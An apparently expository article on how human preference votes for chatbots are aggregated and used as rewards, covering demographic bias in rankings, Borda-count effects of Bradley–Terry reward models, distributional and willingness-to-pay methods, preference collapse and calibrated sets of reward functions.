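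Petrova and colleagues designed the HUMAINE ranking to correct the bias of open voting sites. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an earlier account of the project, argues that these sites probably attract too many technically minded voters. For the ranking, the researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, stratified by age, ethnicity and politics, to compare 28 chatbots after conversations of at least three turns. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison.

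Age mattered most. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A site with mostly young voters would be a poor guide to what older people like.

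Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found that results differ by language even within open voting. They split LMArena's votes by prompt language and looked for a maximal lottery, a mixture of models that no other model beats on average. For the pooled votes, the maximal lottery was Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, which did noticeably worse in some languages. A mixture of four models had a higher win rate in its worst language than Gemini 2.5 Pro had in its own.

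Gemini 2.5 Pro also came first in HUMAINE, with a probability of 95.6%, so the biases of open voting don't seem to have changed the winner. But two populations can agree on the winner and still have very different preference rates. Measuring the bias in those rates would require showing the same pairs of answers to open voters and to a representative sample, which neither study did. Prolific's participants also chose to join a website for paid studies, and census weights correct only for the characteristics the researchers recorded.

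### Pooled votes and the Borda count

So far the goal has been a correct rate for each pair of answers, but developers also use votes to score each answer and then train a chatbot to write high-scoring answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that when voters disagree and all pairs of answers are compared equally often, the scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model rank answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a random voter prefers the answer to another one.

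This is because the log loss is lowest when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the scores must rank the answers by their actual average win rates.

This order can differ from the order of average benefit. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of reader and three lengths of summary. The numbers are each reader's benefit:

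| Summary | Readers who like long ones | Readers who like short ones | Readers who like medium ones | Average benefit | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.42 |

The Borda counts here are calculated as if readers always vote for the summary that benefits them more and split evenly when they are indifferent. The medium summary wins two thirds of its comparisons, although it has the lowest average benefit. When Shirali and colleagues let readers sometimes vote for the summary that benefits them less, its win rate falls to 50.3%, but it stays in first place.

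The Borda count also depends on which answers appear in the comparisons. In another of their examples, raising one answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two comes first, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's opinions.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited anonymous comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the higher average benefit. A Borda count ranks answers in the same order as average benefit if people's benefits vary around the average in the same way for every answer. But it gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by voting against a strong rival of their favourite.

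### A distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to give each answer a distribution of scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and

Pr(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises the log loss on single votes. A large σ suggests that people disagree about the answer for reasons the model can't see.

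They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The model wasn't told which criterion each rater used. When it was trained on both kinds of votes, the responses' text explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for helpfulness votes alone and 77% for harmlessness votes alone. The lower figure for the combined votes shows that the method detected the hidden disagreement.

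They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so 25% of the time. A version that assigns a probability to each score on a fixed list did so 32% of the time when they compared mean scores, but 13% when they compared each answer's first percentile, which penalises disagreement. Accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

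The method helps mainly when disagreement about an answer suggests a problem with it. If people disagree only because their tastes differ, penalising disagreement favours bland answers. The estimated spread also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, because single anonymous votes can't show whether people disagree with each other or are each unsure.

Shirali and colleagues later found that they can approximately correct DPO towards average benefit if each vote comes with a little information about the voter, namely the same person's vote on another pair.

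### The share who prefer an answer and how much they care

A preference rate measures how many people prefer an option, not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it has an average effect of −0.8 + 4 = +3.2, but 80% of users vote against it. A model that predicts a 0.8 preference rate for leaving the grant out is perfectly accurate, and a chatbot that follows that prediction doesn't mention the grant.

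Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same point about different prompts. Close to 100% of people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and about as many prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so a developer can't determine from the votes which fault to fix first.

Labellers said how much they would pay for the better answer, in more than 25,000 judgments. This took them only 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary vote. In a small test where labellers could compare whole models directly, training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In a full training run, the two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighted by the amounts, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%.

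Labellers didn't have to pay the amounts they stated, and people often overstate what they would pay. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which prevents rich labellers from dominating but assumes that everyone cares equally overall. The method can therefore compare the importance of two faults, but it doesn't determine how to weigh one person's benefit against another's.

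### Training a chatbot to maximise a predicted share

Suppose the reward is the predicted share of people who prefer the chatbot's answer to a fixed alternative. Training favors answers with high predictions, and some predictions are high only by mistake. Take 100 candidate answers that all have a true rate of 0.5, and a model whose errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 100 predictions averages about 0.625, so a model that is right on average can overestimate the answer that training selects by about 12.5 percentage points.

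The earlier tests don't catch this, because they use answers from before training. The remedy is to collect new votes on the answers the chatbot now writes, and to stop training when the predicted share keeps rising but the share in the new votes doesn't.

Minority preferences can disappear from a model's output even if every prediction is right. If 70% of people prefer B to A, the model gets the highest reward by always writing B. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but a weak penalty does little to prevent the collapse. Suppose the original model writes A and B equally often, and the reward is the Bradley–Terry score. With a penalty of strength τ, the trained model's odds of writing B are (7/3)^(1/τ). It writes B 70% of the time for τ = 1, but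 99.98% of the time for τ = 0.1. The 2024 paper proposes a penalty under which the best policy writes each answer as often as people prefer it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the collapse most affects groups with few votes in the data.

Always writing B isn't necessarily wrong, because it gives more users their preferred answer than any mixture of A and B would. Variety helps if the chatbot can offer several answers or find out which one a user wants.

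### A set of reward functions that reproduces the split

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* represents minority preferences by training several reward functions, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the functions that score B higher equals the share of people who prefer B. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first and last functions score B higher, then 70% of people should prefer B. A developer can then train one chatbot on each function and show users all the answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the weights.

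Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but about 1/ε functions are enough for an average squared error of ε. The researchers build the set by training one reward model on the vote fractions, training the next on the remaining errors, and refitting the weights after each step.

They used four datasets with several judgments per pair. Three averaged between 3.5 and 7.6 human votes per pair, and the fourth had ten simulated votes. Sets of two to four functions often had a lower squared error than any single function that always picks a side, and the gains tapered off at about six functions. The single function is a weak baseline, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can report a probability of 0.7 instead of picking a side. The set's advantage is that each function represents a consistent point of view.

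Training on single votes should also work in principle, but the researchers didn't test this. The functions may not match real groups of people, since many different mixtures produce the same rates. A set of functions that is right about every pair can still be wrong about how many people would rank an answer first out of three.

### Why rates can still be good rewards

No method can recover how much people care from single votes alone. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) quantifies the resulting loss in average benefit. In its model, each answer gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and people vote according to a Bradley–Terry formula with steepness β. At β = 5, someone who gets the full benefit from one answer and none from the other votes for the better answer 99.3% of the time. Even at this steepness, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the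 best possible average benefit when each person votes once and there are many possible answers.

The worst case is a population in which a small minority benefits greatly from one answer and everyone else benefits slightly from all the others. With the right group sizes, every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons, so it is impossible to tell from the votes which one is best.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit by using the rates directly. It trains a chatbot to win at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other chatbot that stays equally close to the original model. These opponents include the chatbot with the highest average benefit, and a chatbot with a much lower benefit couldn't win half of its comparisons against that one. Reward models that give each answer a single score have a weaker guarantee, which can worsen exponentially as β grows. These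 are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

A rate also has a political advantage, because it counts everyone equally and nobody gains influence by claiming to care more. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Rates are safer as rewards if the developer keeps them separate by group. Return to the programmers and students, and suppose that 65% of programmers and 60% of students prefer a third answer, C, to the same alternative:

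| Answer | Programmers | Students | Two thirds programmers | Half programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 95% | 20% | 70% | 57.5% |
| C | 65% | 60% | 63.3% | 62.5% |

B has the higher pooled rate unless programmers fall below 57% of users, when C does. If the reward is the lower of the two group rates, C scores higher whatever the share of programmers. Khalaf and colleagues apply the same principle to mixtures of models, choosing the mixture with the highest win rate in its worst group. The drawback is that a small group can decide the outcome, even though its rate is estimated from the fewest votes.
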